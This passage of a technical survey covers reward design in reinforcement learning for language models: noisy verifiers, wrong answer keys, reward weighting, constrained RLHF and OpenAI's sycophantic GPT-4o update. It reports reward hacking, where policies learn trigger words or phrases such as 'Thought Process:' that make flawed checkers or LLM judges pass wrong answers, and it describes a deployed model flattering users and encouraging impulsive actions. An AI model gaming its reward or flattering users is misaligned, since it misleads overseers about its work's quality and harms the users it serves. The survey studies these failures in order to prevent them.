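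El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty the final accuracy is lower too. For example, under the exponential formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.25 and a starting accuracy of 10%, a perfect checker multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴, which raises accuracy to 86%. The checker with error rates of 10% and 20% multiplies them by e^2.8, which raises accuracy to only 65%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also reports a lasting gap in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics, which sampling many more answers per prompt did not close.

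The effect of errors also depends on how they cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. In one version, they reversed every test result for some groups of answers, which reverses the sign of every advantage in those groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 60% of its normal size. The average validation score stayed within one point of the clean result at error rates of up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage, with the best score falling from 0.900 to 0.864 at an error rate of 10%.

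Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time a prompt came up, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on wrong answers that a language model had written. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct in some earlier work that had found little harm from such labels. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, training only on wrong ones lowered scores by 8 to 10 percentage points. When half the labels were wrong, neither the correction by Cai and colleagues nor four other improved algorithms did much better than ordinary GRPO.

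Human labeling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Training on the original labels led to 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In a domain like this, an error estimate is more useful for fixing the labels than for adjusting the reward.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

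Even in a domain where the checker has a low error rate, a policy can still exploit the errors if it can reproduce them, as with the rare quirk in the first section. If a checker passes every correct answer, and passes only the 1% of wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, J is 0.99 and the correction above changes the rewards by only about 0.01, but a policy that learns to use the phrase will pass every time.

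*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately flawed checkers in a controlled setting and concluded that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome well. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. Periodic access to a perfect checker helped, but preventing collapse required using it on every second training step.

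Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judge tended to approve answers that began with generic reasoning phrases. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Errors that the policy cannot easily trigger do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tests that passed some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. Repairing the tests removed the inflation and added little capability. A developer deciding how far to trust a domain therefore needs to measure the average error rate and also search the policy's current answers for false passes that it can repeat.

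Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy. Even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, but the gain from random rewards did not carry over to Llama models.

### Weighting several rewards

Many pipelines add several rewards with fixed weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to a language model's rubric score, 0.2 each to format and citations, and 0.1 to search behavior. The rubric gets the largest weight because it provides the main signal about content. The weights reflect how important each reward is, which may differ from how reliable it is.

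In GRPO, a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. Suppose four reports have rubric scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, citation scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and equal scores on everything else. The weighted sums of these two rewards are 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.40. The report with the best rubric score gets an advantage of −0.63, because the citation scores vary far more. Standardizing each reward separately before weighting would give the rubric its intended influence, but would also amplify noise in any reward that barely varies.

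### Capping a reward that has stopped helping

With a fixed weight, training keeps pushing a reward up after increases have stopped improving quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a target for each reward instead. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured how well the intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. They used the average of several other automatic measures of language quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true reward.

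Maximizing either reward alone made the true reward rise and then fall. The proxy point is the level of the maximized reward at which the true reward peaks. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate proxy points. Fitting a surface to the results of several runs located the best pair.

The constrained method keeps the policy close to the starting model while holding each average reward at its target. A multiplier for each reward changes during training:

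new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (target − current average reward)

With a target of 0.20 and a step size of 10, an average reward of 0.15 raises the multiplier by 0.5, and an average of 0.22 lowers it by 0.2. The method converts the multiplier into a weight between −1 and 1. If the average stays above the target for long enough, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down.

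Over five random seeds, this version reached a higher true reward than PPO with fixed weights. Ten tuning runs were used to choose PPO's weights, the same number used to find the targets. The constrained method was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% reduced the true reward, so they have to be fairly accurate.

This is direct evidence that a domain-level limit can reduce overoptimization, though it comes from a small model with simple rewards. The targets and the evaluation also used the same measure of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model, but used a gold model to find the proxy point. A developer without a gold model would need human ratings at several stages of training. The cap also applies only to averages, so a few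 answers could exploit the reward heavily while the rest keep the average at its target.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

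According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes can cause harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings and a second new signal both score them 0.4 and 0.9. Adding either signal alone, at 20% of the total weight, leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.64 to 0.58. If both are added at 20% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.66 to 0.58.

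More precise uncertainty estimates might not have helped, because the error was treating users' approval as quality. With enough ratings, a reward model could predict that approval very accurately, and every member of an ensemble could agree. OpenAI's trial with a small number of users had a related weakness, since it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward. The trial's results were positive, and so were most offline evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy for launch decisions. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

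The case involved a deployed model and real users, so it provides evidence that simulations cannot. It does not show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Isolating the reward's effect would require training the same update without it, and OpenAI's account gives no results from such a run. DeepSeek's and GLM-5's choices show which rewards their developers trusted, but not how the alternatives would have performed. Meta's comparison of margins for Llama 2 included a version without them, but it tested only reward models.
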